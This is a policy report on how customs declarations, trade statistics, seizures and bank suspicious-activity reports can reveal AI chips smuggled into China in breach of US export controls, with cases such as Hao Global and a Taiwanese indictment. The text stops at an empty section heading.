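# Using customs and financial records to detect AI chip smuggling

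## The export controls and the records a diverted chip leaves behind

AI chips are the processors that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence systems. The American firm Nvidia designs most of them, and data centres hold them in servers, typically with eight chips each. The United States has restricted their sale to China since October 2022, but large numbers have still reached the country. The exact number is unknown. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimate that around 140,000 chips reached China this way in 2024, with a plausible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

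Most AI chip smuggling works by diversion, in which someone declares one buyer or destination and the goods go to another. The goods often pass through an intermediate country on the way. Such transshipment is legal in itself and makes up much of Singapore's trade. A server that crosses three borders generates customs declarations, waybills, invoices and bank transfers, and investigators, journalists and researchers have used such records to trace chips into China. How much these records can prove depends on which sales needed a licence, so this section covers the export rules first.

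### What the United States controls, and since when

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces US export controls. On 7 October 2022 it imposed a licence requirement on exports to China of advanced AI chips and much of the machinery for making them. BIS said in a later press release that the purpose was to limit China's ability to buy or manufacture chips "critical for military advantage".

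The controls apply to chips above certain performance thresholds. Nvidia therefore sold China the A800 and H800, slightly weaker versions of its A100 and H100 that fell below the thresholds, and for a year Chinese companies could import them lawfully. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on H800s. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed that gap on 17 October 2023 with its rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Nvidia's next product for the Chinese market, the H20, was below the new thresholds, but in April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for that chip too. In July it told Nvidia that it would grant the licences.

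A larger opening followed on 15 January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for applications to sell certain chips to China with case-by-case review. A summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), lists the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, among the eligible products. The seller must certify that supply in the United States is sufficient, submit to third-party testing there, and screen both customers and remote users. The policy covers exports from the United States, so a lawful H200 sale leaves an American export filing. The policy also means that an H200 in a Chinese data centre is no longer evidence of smuggling on its own.

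The most recent change, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unacceptable. Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in the United States are exempt if the seller meets certain reporting duties. BIS can add countries, and it threatens governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter controls. A Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), noted that the rule followed press reports that the Commerce Department had knowingly ignored smuggling. The rule came out as President Trump left for a meeting with Xi Jinping.

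### Why the first sale looked lawful

Before November 2026, an ordinary company in Malaysia or Singapore could buy the best Nvidia servers without a US export licence, because neither country was in the groups for which BIS required one for AI chips. The Biden administration tried to change this in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the scheme, and the November 2026 rule formally rescinds it.

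Since 17 November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the company's own office is in Kuala Lumpur. After the Diffusion Rule lapsed, exporters asked whether this requirement still applied. The Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that it did in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May.

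So the legality of a Malaysian sale depended on whom the buyer was acting for and where the servers would go next, and neither fact had to appear on the order. A front company, which buys in its own name for a hidden customer, conceals both. Grunewald and Fist retell a case that the news site The Information pieced together from procurement documents and interviews with smugglers, Nvidia employees and distributors. A company in eastern China ordered about 2,400 H100s for $120 million through a Malaysian broker. The broker helped it set up a Malaysian company and rented space in a local data centre, where the chips stayed for some weeks before going on to China. No court has tested this account, which comes from press reporting. If it is right, most of the paperwork for the purchase and the shipment to Malaysia could have been completely accurate, because a Malaysian company did buy the servers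 and they did arrive in Malaysia.

Sellers had little reason to investigate more closely who would end up with their chips. Criminal liability under US export law requires a wilful violation. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving that a company knew about the violation, but Grunewald and Fist report that it has been reluctant to do so. They conclude that the system rewards firms for knowing as little as possible about the final owner.

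Under the new licence requirement, BIS sees the buyer's name before the servers leave. This is an improvement, because an official as well as a salesman will now scrutinise a company that is a few weeks old and has no visible business. A front company with a plausible history may still pass. Smugglers can also change routes. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research organisation that investigates illicit networks, traced shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through India as well as Malaysia, and India is not one of the five countries.

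### The route of one server

*Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, Harithas's study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, divides chip smuggling into four stages: buying the chips, evading customs controls, leaving the port, and transshipment. Following a single server from the beginning makes it easier to see where records arise.

The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the chips to Nvidia's design. Nvidia sells them to a company such as Supermicro or Dell, which builds them into servers. If the assembly plant is also in Taiwan, the chips don't cross a border at this point, and the only records are the companies' own invoices, packing lists and serial numbers. If the plant is elsewhere, Taiwan's customs service receives an export declaration and the other country's customs service receives an import entry. Both documents include an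 HS code, the internationally standardised number for classifying goods.

The assembler sells the finished server to a distributor, who may sell it to a reseller. There can be several such intermediaries between Nvidia and the user. Each sale adds an invoice and a payment, but the server may not move, and a sale within one country does not go through customs.

Then the front company places its order. The company registry has a file listing its directors, shareholders and address. The airline or freight forwarder issues an air waybill for the server's flight to Malaysia, and Malaysian customs records the import. The front company's bank sends payment to the seller's bank, usually after the front company has received money from the hidden customer.

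The declarations up to this point can be true, but those filed when the server leaves again may not be. According to Financial Times reporting that Grunewald and Fist cite, merchants in Malaysia, Japan and Indonesia often shipped servers or chips to Hong Kong and took them over the border to Shenzhen. A lawful re-export would produce a new declaration, a new waybill and an entry in Hong Kong. A smuggler may file all of these with a false description of the goods or a false destination, so the documents for the leg investigators most need to see are the least trustworthy. In The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia’s gear*, a source familiar with the practice describes doctored export papers and mislabelled products.

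False statements can also come earlier. In early 2025, Singapore authorities arrested three people on suspicion of misrepresenting the final destination of $390 million worth of servers that had gone to Malaysia. The arrests don't prove the allegation, and the $390 million is the value of the servers in question, not of servers shown to have reached China.

| Record | Typical contents | Who holds it | What outsiders can see |
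|---|---|---|---|
| Export declaration | Sender, receiver, HS code, quantity, value, stated destination | Customs service of the country of departure | Monthly totals; single entries for some countries, through data vendors |
| Import entry | Importer, supplier, HS code, quantity, value, origin | Customs service of the country of arrival | Monthly totals; single entries for some countries, through data vendors |
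| Air waybill | Shipper, consignee, route, weight, number of pieces | Airline and freight forwarder | Very little |
| Invoice and packing list | Model, price, often serial numbers | Seller and buyer; customs may hold copies | Nothing, unless a court case or a leak brings it out |
| Bank transfer | Payer, payee, amount, date | The banks along the payment chain | Nothing |
| Company registration | Directors, shareholders, address, founding date | Company registry | Usually an extract, often for a fee |
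| Public tender or contract | Buyer, supplier, product, price | The purchasing institution or a procurement website | The published text |

No single organization has records of the whole chain. Malaysian customs does not see the payment from China, and the bank sees a payment for "computer equipment" but cannot check what was shipped. US banks must report transactions that they suspect of involving a crime, but those reports are confidential. An investigator has to match records from different sources by company name, date, quantity, weight or value. Serial numbers would make this far easier, but they are mostly kept in company files.

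Company registers are the most open of these sources and the easiest to overrate, because they show only the shareholders a company has named, who may be nominees or other companies. C4ADS examined Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that Bloomberg and The New York Times reported to be Southeast Asia's largest importer of Nvidia hardware, with $4.6 billion of imports from 2022 to 2025. It concluded that the firm's ultimate owners may have ties to China, but such ties would not establish that any servers were diverted.

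The final buyer sometimes publishes the evidence. Chinese public universities announce tenders and contracts, and C4ADS found in them at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, that universities and research institutes procured between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were items inside much larger contracts. A tender names the product and the buyer but not the route the chips took. One example in C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) is a tender from Shanghai Maritime University for two A800s and ten gaming cards, for the remote control of a container terminal. The university had not yet awarded the contract, so the tender shows only that it wanted the chips. Even a completed purchase of an A800 would not prove smuggling, because importers could bring that model in legally until late 2023 and somebody may be selling old stock.

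### What American export filings miss

An exporter sending goods of this value out of the United States must normally file an electronic declaration with the US government, naming the receiver, the destination and the goods. The database of these declarations has a large gap for tracing missing chips, because it omits shipments that never pass through the United States. For example, if a company assembles a server in Taiwan from chips made there and flies it to Malaysia, nobody files an American declaration.

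American law still covers that server. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS claims authority over goods made abroad with US technology, and the November 2026 rule keeps this provision's worldwide reach for advanced chips, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS therefore has jurisdiction over far more shipments than it has data on. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, stated that BIS had no reliable way of knowing where exported chips were supposed to be, and proposed a registry of chips and their owners.

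Two years later Grunewald and Fist suggested a simpler version. Anyone who moved or sold more than 100 controlled items in a transaction involving a foreign place or party would have to notify BIS within a month. These reports would reveal resales between foreign distributors that no customs office records. A smuggler could fail to report, but investigators could then start with the last reported owner of the missing server. The new licence applications and reports give BIS some of this information for five countries. A shipment from Taiwan to Japan still produces no comparable American record, and the Financial Times listed Japan among the places from which merchants sent servers to Hong Kong.

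### Renting is not smuggling

A Chinese company that cannot import an H100 can rent one in, say, a Malaysian data centre and use it over the internet. For years, US export controls generally did not cover this. BIS issued an advisory opinion in January 2009 that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its regulations, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein.

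Customs records, however complete, cannot reveal that a data centre is renting its chips to a customer in China. The import is genuine, the declared destination is correct and there is no second shipment to find. A data centre that rents all its chips to a customer in Beijing has the same import file as one that serves Malaysian banks. The evidence of renting is in customer contracts, payments and usage logs.

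The November 2026 rule extends export controls to large-scale renting. Sellers now need a licence to ship advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers. The rule adds together the capacity of linked data centres, which makes it harder to stay below the threshold by spreading a customer over several sites.

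The rule also covers chips already in place. An operator that later starts renting above the threshold to such customers needs a licence for the change of use. Operators that were doing so before publication have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or face possible restrictions on future exports. Recommender systems for online shops and social media are exempt. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments contestable, so not every past rental to a Chinese firm should be treated as a violation.

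One of the smuggling routes that Grunewald and Fist model is a real cloud company in a third country that buys servers in volume, keeps some and sends the rest to China. Its imports and customers would look ordinary, so only an outbound shipment or a count of its servers would reveal the smuggling.

### Two uses for the same records

Enforcing the export controls requires enough evidence about particular people and consignments to refuse a licence, stop a shipment or convict someone. The same records could also help inspectors check an international agreement that required states to report their AI chips, by comparing the chips a country had imported with those it had declared. However, the government under suspicion might also run the customs service that supplied the figures, a problem that US prosecutors mostly do not face.

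## Trade statistics and customs shipment records

Customs authorities publish monthly import and export totals by product and partner country. Anyone can download these totals, so they are a natural place to start looking for diverted chips.

### What an HS code covers

The first six digits of an HS code mean the same thing in every country that uses the system, and countries can add digits of their own. Nvidia's AI chips are graphics processors (GPUs), a type of chip that also runs video games. They can fall under several codes, depending on the form in which they are shipped.

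| HS code | Official category, in short | What it can contain |
|---|---|---|
| 8542.31 | Integrated circuits: processors and controllers | A bare GPU, before anyone mounts it on a board |
| 8471.50 | Processing units of computers | A complete server |
| 8471.80 | Other units of computers | A graphics card |
| 8473.30 | Parts and accessories of computers | A board with GPUs on it, a memory module, an empty server case |

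Customs authorities differ on which goods belong under 8471.80 and which under 8473.30, so an exporter and an importer can honestly declare the same graphics card under different codes.

The HS codes that cover AI chips and servers do not depend on speed, whereas BIS decides mainly by performance whether a chip needs a licence. An H100, a gaming card and an H20 that Nvidia is licensed to sell in China can all share one code. American export filings also include a separate export-control number, but statistical offices publish their totals by HS code. The most useful clue in those totals is therefore the value of the goods. AI servers cost so much that a few thousand of them visibly raise a country's monthly figure, and a high average price per unit or per kilogram suggests that the goods are not gaming cards.

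### Comparing two countries' figures

Every international sale should appear in two countries' trade records, as an export in one and an import in the other. Mirror statistics compare the two records. Suppose country A makes servers, country B is a trading hub, and A's government forbids most sales to country C. The figures below are invented, in millions of dollars for one year.

| Trade flow | Recorded by A as exports | Recorded by the partner as imports from A |
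|---|---|---|
| A to B | 300 | 226 |
| A to C | 10 | 90 |

Import values usually include freight and insurance, and export values usually do not. If these add 2 per cent, B should have recorded imports of $306 million, which is $80 million more than it did, while C recorded $80 million more than the expected $10 million or so. It looks as though servers worth $80 million left A with paperwork naming B as the destination and ended up in C.

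Even if that is true, it may not be a crime. Statistical offices generally leave out goods that only pass through a country, so servers moved from one plane to another in B's free-trade zone would not count as B's imports. C's customs service would still record A as their country of origin, because importers normally declare where goods were made. Whether anyone broke the law depends on whether the sale had a licence and on what the exporter knew and declared.

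Gaps between export and import records also have ordinary causes. A shipment that leaves in December may arrive in January. The exporter may classify the goods as servers while the importer classifies them as parts. Exchange rates move, clerks make typing errors, and some governments suppress figures that would reveal one company's business. For goods this expensive, a single late planeload can shift a monthly comparison by tens of millions of dollars.

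Diversion can also leave no gap between the exporting and importing countries' trade figures. When a Malaysian front company buys servers from Taiwan, Taiwan records an export, Malaysia records an import, and the figures agree. If the company then sends the servers to Hong Kong as "computer parts" and the receiver repeats that description, the second pair of figures agrees too. A large gap is a good reason to look at individual entries, but a small gap is only weak evidence that no diversion took place.

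### Taiwan's exports to Malaysia

The trade figures that attracted most attention were for GPUs going from Taiwan to Malaysia. In the first quarter of 2025 these exports came to $3.6 billion, nearly as much as in all of 2024, according to The Economist. March alone brought almost $2 billion, more than three times the February figure. Taiwan recorded another $2.74 billion in April, for a total of $6.45 billion in four months. (That total implies a first quarter of $3.71 billion, slightly more than The Economist's figure.)

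A rough estimate of the number of servers and the power they need helps show whether Malaysia could have used all this hardware itself. Taiwanese prosecutors valued Supermicro servers with advanced Nvidia chips at about NT$10 million ($312,500) each, according to Focus Taiwan's *Three detained over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips to Hong Kong*. At that price, $6.45 billion would buy about 20,600 eight-chip servers, or 165,000 chips. That is more than Grunewald and Fist's central estimate of the chips smuggled into China in all of 2024. Each server draws roughly 10 to 14 kilowatts, so running them all would take between 200 and 300 megawatts, before cooling.

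A handful of large data centres could use that much electricity, and Malaysia was building on a large scale. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes the country as on track to rank third in the world for data centres by 2026. The forecast doesn't show how many halls had power in April 2025, but it makes domestic use a serious explanation for the surge.

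The timing also has an innocent explanation. The AI Diffusion Rule would have limited Malaysia's AI chip imports from mid-May 2025, so buyers had good reason to order early until the Trump administration dropped the rule that month.

The Economist cited the export figures to support a lawyer's remark that Chinese companies can get restricted chips fairly easily by setting up subsidiaries in the region, not as evidence of smuggling into China. Servers obtained this way might never leave Malaysia. The Malaysian government investigated reports that a Chinese company was using Nvidia servers in the country for AI development and found no evidence of illicit trade, according to The Standard's *Malaysia customs seizes AI chips worth 13 mln at Kuala Lumpur airport*.

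So the surge alone is weak evidence of smuggling, but it doesn't rule smuggling out. If a tenth of the servers, with about 16,500 chips, had gone on to China, Taiwan's export figures would have been the same.

### Searching for single shipments

Researchers can search the description field of shipment records sold by data vendors for a chip name such as "A100", then look up the sender and receiver in company registers. They can do a similar search of Chinese procurement documents to identify buyers.

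C4ADS searched both procurement documents and trade records in an investigation with The New York Times, which published its article in August 2024. It reviewed more than 100,000 public procurement documents for restricted chips and servers that would contain them, and identified 12 state-affiliated buyers that had purchased such chips since the controls began. Some of the organisations in the documents were on the Entity List, a US government list of foreign parties that exporters may not supply without a licence. In trade records, C4ADS found a Vietnamese company that appeared to import servers with restricted Nvidia chips from Taiwan and had sent similar hardware to a recipient in Beijing. Without serial numbers, nobody can use such records to show that the servers from Taiwan were the ones sent to Beijing.

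In May 2025 All Eyes on Wagner, an investigative group also known as INPACT, reported six shipments of A100s and H100s, worth $642,060 in total, to two Chinese companies. It had searched export data and investigated the companies named there. In July and October 2024, a Vietnamese electronics company sent consignments of 8 and 16 A100s to a Hong Kong firm that a press article identified as a subsidiary of a Suzhou manufacturer. In February and March 2025, a Malaysian freight forwarder sent two consignments by air to a buyer in Chengdu.

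There is much less evidence about the Chengdu case than about the Suzhou one. The record lists the forwarder as the sender, so INPACT could not identify the supplier. It found nothing about the buyer beyond an address in a high-tech zone. INPACT suggested that a Huawei computing centre in the area might benefit from the chips, based on the location rather than on anything in the shipment records.

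In *Covert Compute*, published in September 2026, C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs in trade data from 2023 to 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million and went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. They may include INPACT's six shipments, since the routes and years overlap, so the two totals can't be added together.

C4ADS says its findings "almost certainly understate" the volume, because it counted only chips mentioned explicitly in the records. The understatement is probably enormous. The 56 chips it found in Chinese procurement contracts cost about $30,000 each. At that price, $13.4 million buys roughly 440 chips over three years. Grunewald and Fist's lowest plausible figure for smuggling is 10,000 chips in 2024 alone. Their estimate may be far too high, but it is more likely that trade-data searches detect only a few per cent of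 the flow, because product names are easy to hide.

C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* describes some of these contracts. In one, a state-owned telecommunications institute bought four A100s for a communications management platform from a supplier that was not an authorised Nvidia distributor. The contract award is good evidence that the institute was getting restricted hardware, but not of when or how the chips entered China, because they may have been stock from before October 2022.

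### How much a product name proves

The person filling in a customs form chooses the description, and officers open only a fraction of the boxes, so a wrong description can go unnoticed. One of the Malaysian consignments that INPACT found was labelled "Geforce graphics NVIDIA H100". No such product exists, because GeForce is Nvidia's brand for gaming cards and the H100 is a data-centre chip. INPACT considered that the label might be a deliberate disguise for restricted H100s, but someone hiding H100s would probably leave out the word investigators search for. It seems at least as likely that a clerk made a mistake or that a seller was passing off a cheaper card as a better one.

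The other Malaysian label, "A100 GPU baseboard", is also ambiguous. INPACT took it to mean a full A100 card. In Nvidia's server range, a baseboard is the large circuit board that holds four or eight GPUs, so the entry might describe one, four or eight chips, or a bare board. Price and weight can help show which it was, if the sender declared them honestly. A search for "A100" can also bring up cables and cooling parts made for the chip, or a faulty card being sent for repair.

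Finding no matches is even weaker evidence, because a smuggler can avoid a match by writing a vaguer description, and vendors don't sell entries for every country. These searches catch people who described restricted chips more or less accurately because they either did not know the rules or did not expect anyone to look.

### Seizures in Malaysia and Taiwan

Unlike researchers, customs officers can open shipments to check what is inside. On 5 June 2026, officers found 72 servers with advanced AI chips in the free-trade zone at Kuala Lumpur International Airport. The shipping documents described them as computer components. According to The Star's *Customs Dept seizes 72 servers with AI chips worth RM53mil* (2026), the servers had come from one Asian country and were bound for another, and officers detained one person.

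Malaysia could act because it had tightened its own law. In July 2025 it announced that exports of high-performance American AI chips would need a permit and at least 30 days' notice to the government (Fortune, 2025). The rule also covers goods in transit, so declaring the servers as components avoided the need for a Malaysian permit as well as questions at the next stop. The description was also plausible, because computer parts have their own HS code, 8473.30, and regularly pass through the airport.

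It is unclear why the officers picked out these crates. The Standard reported that the airport's customs director, Zulkifli Muhammad, mentioned an inspection but declined to give further details while the investigation continued. The reason could have been a routine check, an odd weight or price on the declaration, or a tip from another government, and each would imply something very different about how useful customs data is.

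Officers in the same zone made a second seizure on 15 October, when they found 30 servers declared as electronic components. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that customs believed the same syndicate was behind both shipments and three other attempts. The linked seizures were worth more than 100 million ringgit in total, according to AsiaOne's *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (2026). The June and October shipments alone were worth about 102 million, so the other cases were probably small. Customs may have known which companies to watch by October, though officials have not said so. Both cases are still under investigation, and the customs department has not named the final destination.

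The Taiwanese case has gone further, to an indictment. On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung charged eight people with breach of trust and document forgery, and a ninth in a related matter (Taipei Times, 2026). The defendants include a distribution manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office, two sales managers from Supermicro's Taiwan branch and the chief executive of a Supermicro distributor, according to Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the charges.

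Prosecutors allege that a group ordered 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips and produced false documents stating that the servers would stay in a rented facility in Taiwan. Because the sale was domestic, the first false statement was in company files. According to the prosecutors' document described in PBS's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026), staff had to visit any customer ordering more than eight such servers. The prosecutors call an Nvidia manager the "key figure" who authorised releasing the chips.

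Of the 130 servers, 74 reached China, according to prosecutors. Fifty went through Indonesia and 16 went directly. The other eight went through Japan and then Hong Kong, with the help of a company that some of the defendants had set up in Japan. Customs officers stopped the remaining 56, whose papers listed Japan as the destination, after they "detected irregularities". The Taipei Times report of the prosecutors' account does not specify the irregularities.

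In May, in what appears to be an earlier stage of the same investigation, a court ordered the detention of three men whom Keelung prosecutors suspected of putting a false product name and a false destination in Northeast Asia on export declarations. Focus Taiwan reported that investigators seized 50 servers in that operation, but it is unclear whether these are among the 56. It is also unclear whether customs started the case. Supermicro says its own cooperation with the authorities led to the arrests of two of its former employees.

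Customs stopped at most 43 per cent of the servers in this scheme, and the rest had already gone. At the prosecutors' price, those 74 servers were worth about $23 million, well above the combined value of the 50 shipments that C4ADS found in three years of trade data.

### Proposals for tighter shipping rules

Harithas proposes measures to address the weaknesses that smugglers exploit at each stage. They are based on approving trustworthy sellers and carriers in advance, because blacklisting a suspicious company only works until it registers under a new name.

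Certification would apply from the initial sale, since only certified distributors could sell controlled chips. This would address the problem of resellers who know little about export law or avoid asking questions. It would require time and money from small dealers and shift business to large ones. It would have done little against the alleged Keelung scheme, because the defendants worked for the kind of established companies that would get a certificate.

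Harithas would then require sellers to use carriers from an approved list and to name the carrier at the time of sale. At present a smuggler can choose a forwarder that cooperates or does not look closely, and redirect the goods once they leave port. An approved list would restrict competition among carriers. It would also cover only the shipment that the seller arranges. A front company that takes delivery in Malaysia could hire any carrier for the next leg, unless the rule also applied to every resale.

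Digital waybills would replace paper documents that people can alter in transit, and would let officials follow a consignment from one carrier to the next. Airlines and customs services in many countries would first have to adopt the same system. Even then, if the sender falsely described the goods at the start, for example as "computer components", every later office would see the same false description.

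Carriers would have to tell BIS about any consignment that the receiver had not collected within a set time. These reports would help BIS, which has few inspectors and often does not know where to send them. Ordinary delays would cause false alarms, and the rule would miss a front company that accepts its delivery on time. It would probably have missed the Malaysian broker case that The Information reported, in which the servers arrived and stayed in a data centre for weeks.

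The study also recommends using modern data analytics to find suspicious patterns that officials would miss by hand. Because smuggled shipments are rare, even accurate software could flag many more honest shipments than smuggled ones. If, hypothetically, there were 100 smuggled shipments among 100,000 honest ones, software that caught every smuggled shipment and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the honest ones would produce 1,000 false alarms for 100 real cases. Officials might accept that ratio if they only had to phone the buyer, but probably not if they had to open crates. The software would also need foreign customs entries, which BIS mostly lacks.

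That is partly why Harithas wants regional units in which BIS experts would work with officers on loan from local customs services. Each customs service sees only its own part of a route, and BIS has no power to open shipments in Malaysia. The units would need money, staff and the consent of governments that may not want to share their traders' records with the United States or offend China. If those governments agreed, the gain could be large. After the June seizure, for instance, a unit with members from both ends of the route could have compared the Malaysian papers for the 72 servers with the export declaration from the country they came from.

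## Bank reports, payment trails and the capacity to follow them up

A smuggler can describe a crate of Nvidia servers as computer parts on a customs form, but the seller still wants the full price. Buyers normally pay for an order this large by bank transfer. The banks keep a record of the transfer, and they have usually asked each customer what its business does and who owns it. US law also requires banks to tell the government when a payment looks criminal.

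### From a bank's suspicion to an export case

A US bank reports a suspicious transaction by filing a suspicious activity report (SAR) with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), an agency of the Treasury. The law firm Paul, Weiss explains that a financial institution must file when it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that a transaction is part of a plan to break or evade any federal law. Export controls are federal law, so the duty covers payments for suspected smuggling. It generally applies to transactions above $5,000, and a single AI server costs about $300,000, so the full payment for even one server would exceed the threshold.

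How much the bank can see depends on how the buyer pays. An ordinary transfer shows the payer, the payee, their banks, the amount and perhaps an invoice number. With a letter of credit, the buyer's bank promises to pay once the seller presents certain documents, so bank staff see an invoice and transport papers that may name the product and the receiver. Companies that trust each other often trade on open account instead, where the seller ships first and the buyer pays later by ordinary transfer. The bank then has little information beyond the transfer details and its customer file, which lists the company's address, owners, stated business and past payments.

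If software or an employee flags unusual activity, a compliance officer looks into it and, if it still looks suspicious, files a suspicious activity report (SAR) with FinCEN. The bank is not allowed to tell the customer. By its own count, FinCEN received about 4.6 million SARs in fiscal year 2023, and very few of them concerned exports. In November 2023 FinCEN and BIS therefore issued a joint notice asking banks to include the key term "FIN-2023-GLOBALEXPORT" in any report about suspected evasion of export controls unrelated to Russia. BIS can find these reports by searching for the term.

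According to Export Compliance Daily's *New Joint Alert With FinCEN Will Result in More Export Enforcement Leads*, the alert asks banks to include in their suspicious activity reports (SARs) any information they have on the goods, the transport companies and the parties' owners. BIS can compare these names with export filings and licence applications. If the names look suspicious enough, its agents can stop a shipment or obtain the account records, and BIS can put a company on the Entity List without a trial. Prosecutors use the account records in court but keep the SAR confidential, so outsiders can rarely tell whether a bank's report started a case.

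The two agencies first tried the method on Russia, issuing joint alerts in June 2022 and May 2023 with a separate key term for Russian cases. By September 2023 they had received 333 reports that used the term, some of which showed American goods going directly to military-related users in Russia. Paul, Weiss cites a FinCEN analysis from that month that valued the reported activity at nearly $1 billion, or about $3 million per report if both figures cover the same reports. FinCEN said the reports had given BIS agents leads and supported additions to the Entity List. This is decent evidence that banks notice export evasion, though the reports describe suspected rather than proven violations.

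### What should make a bank suspicious

The 2023 notice lists 13 red flags. Five of them bear closely on AI chips, and all five can have an innocent explanation.

| Red flag | Why it is suspicious | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The goods do not fit the buyer's line of business | The company may be buying for someone else | It is starting a new business |
| The receiver is a logistics firm, trading company or mail centre | Such firms pass goods on, so the real user is missing from the papers | Forwarders lawfully receive goods for clients |
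| The buyer pays far more than the market price | A buyer who could get the goods legally would not pay the premium | Stock is short and the buyer is in a hurry |
| The payment was due from a country of concern, and at the last minute comes from somewhere else | The change hides the source of the money | A corporate group pays from another subsidiary's account |
| The company has almost no web presence | Front companies often exist only on paper | Many small wholesalers have no website |

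In October 2024, BIS guidance reminded banks that export regulations forbid anyone to finance a transaction while knowing that a violation has happened or is about to happen, and that "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability. BIS advised banks to check customers against its lists when they open an account and regularly afterwards, and to review past payments for red flags. For checks made before a payment goes through, it asked banks to use only a narrower set of names. That limit is reasonable given how many payments a large bank handles in a day, but a bank may become suspicious only after the servers have left.

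In May 2025 BIS published warning signs specific to AI chips, mainly for sellers and data-centre operators. One was a customer that had never bought such chips before the controls began. Another was a data centre that could not show it had enough electricity and cooling to run them. A bank is unlikely to know about the cooling, but it can see whether a company's account is only a few weeks old. It may also know whether the company has a Chinese parent. If it does, the sale needs a licence.

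### Hao Global

The best-documented payment trail comes from a Houston case. The Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* reports that Alan Hao Hsu and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China* reported that the company had been inactive from 2014 until October 2024 and that its office was vacant. The company then paid $53 million for chips.

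In October 2024 Hao Global bought 60 H100 baseboards from the computer maker Lenovo for $10.8 million, according to The Wire China's reconstruction of the purchases from court papers. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance staff that the user was in the United States, but the actual buyer was a company in Shenzhen. A courier took the boards from North Carolina to New York, then flew them to Singapore and on to Hong Kong. Nothing in the court papers indicates that Lenovo took part in the scheme. If each board held eight chips, Hao Global paid $22,500 per chip, so a bank watching for inflated prices would have had no reason to object to the payment.

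The second order best shows what bank records can add. On 15 January 2025 a Hong Kong logistics company called Fortune Global wired Hao Global $1.5 million. Two days later Hsu paid Lenovo a deposit of the same amount on a $55.6 million order for 300 baseboards. He told Lenovo that the user was an AI company in Thailand. Someone with only the sales papers would have looked for a Thai data centre, but the transfer leads to Hong Kong. The identical sums and the two-day gap also make it hard to argue that Fortune Global was paying for something else.

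Most of the money arrived less directly. The Justice Department says that Hsu and Hao Global received more than $50 million in transfers originating in China. According to CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China*, Chinese buyers paid Hsu through accounts in Thailand, Malaysia and Singapore. In *Criminal Complaint*, BIS agent O'Neill (2025) swore that at least $1.5 million came straight from the Hong Kong logistics company and that Chinese companies sent other funds indirectly, for example through front companies. Hao Global's bank would therefore have seen many payers in South-East Asia, and investigators had to trace the money back at least one more step to reach China.

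The payments were much smaller than the $160 million given in headlines, which is the value of what Hsu agreed to buy. Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025) reported the order as $160,815,000. The $53 million that Hao Global paid is about a third of that, and O'Neill puts the purchases at $60 million or more.

The case apparently did not start with financial evidence, although nobody outside the government can be sure. The first known intervention came in February 2025, when BIS agents in Atlanta detained part of the second order, which, according to CyberScoop, had incorrect and misclassified shipping information. In May, agents received a tip about pallets of Nvidia chips in a New Jersey warehouse, and an undercover agent visited two days later. The Justice Department's announcement does not mention a bank report. A SAR could still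 have prompted the check in Atlanta, and O'Neill notes that his affidavit leaves out some of what he knows.

A later ransom payment also became evidence. Agents quietly removed the chips from the warehouse, and the people waiting for them seem to have thought the chips had been stolen. According to the investigators' account in The Wire China, someone linked to Fortune Global offered the undercover agent a $1 million ransom, and an associate wired it to a government-controlled account. Two other men charged in the investigation, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, have pleaded not guilty.

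### Janford Realtor

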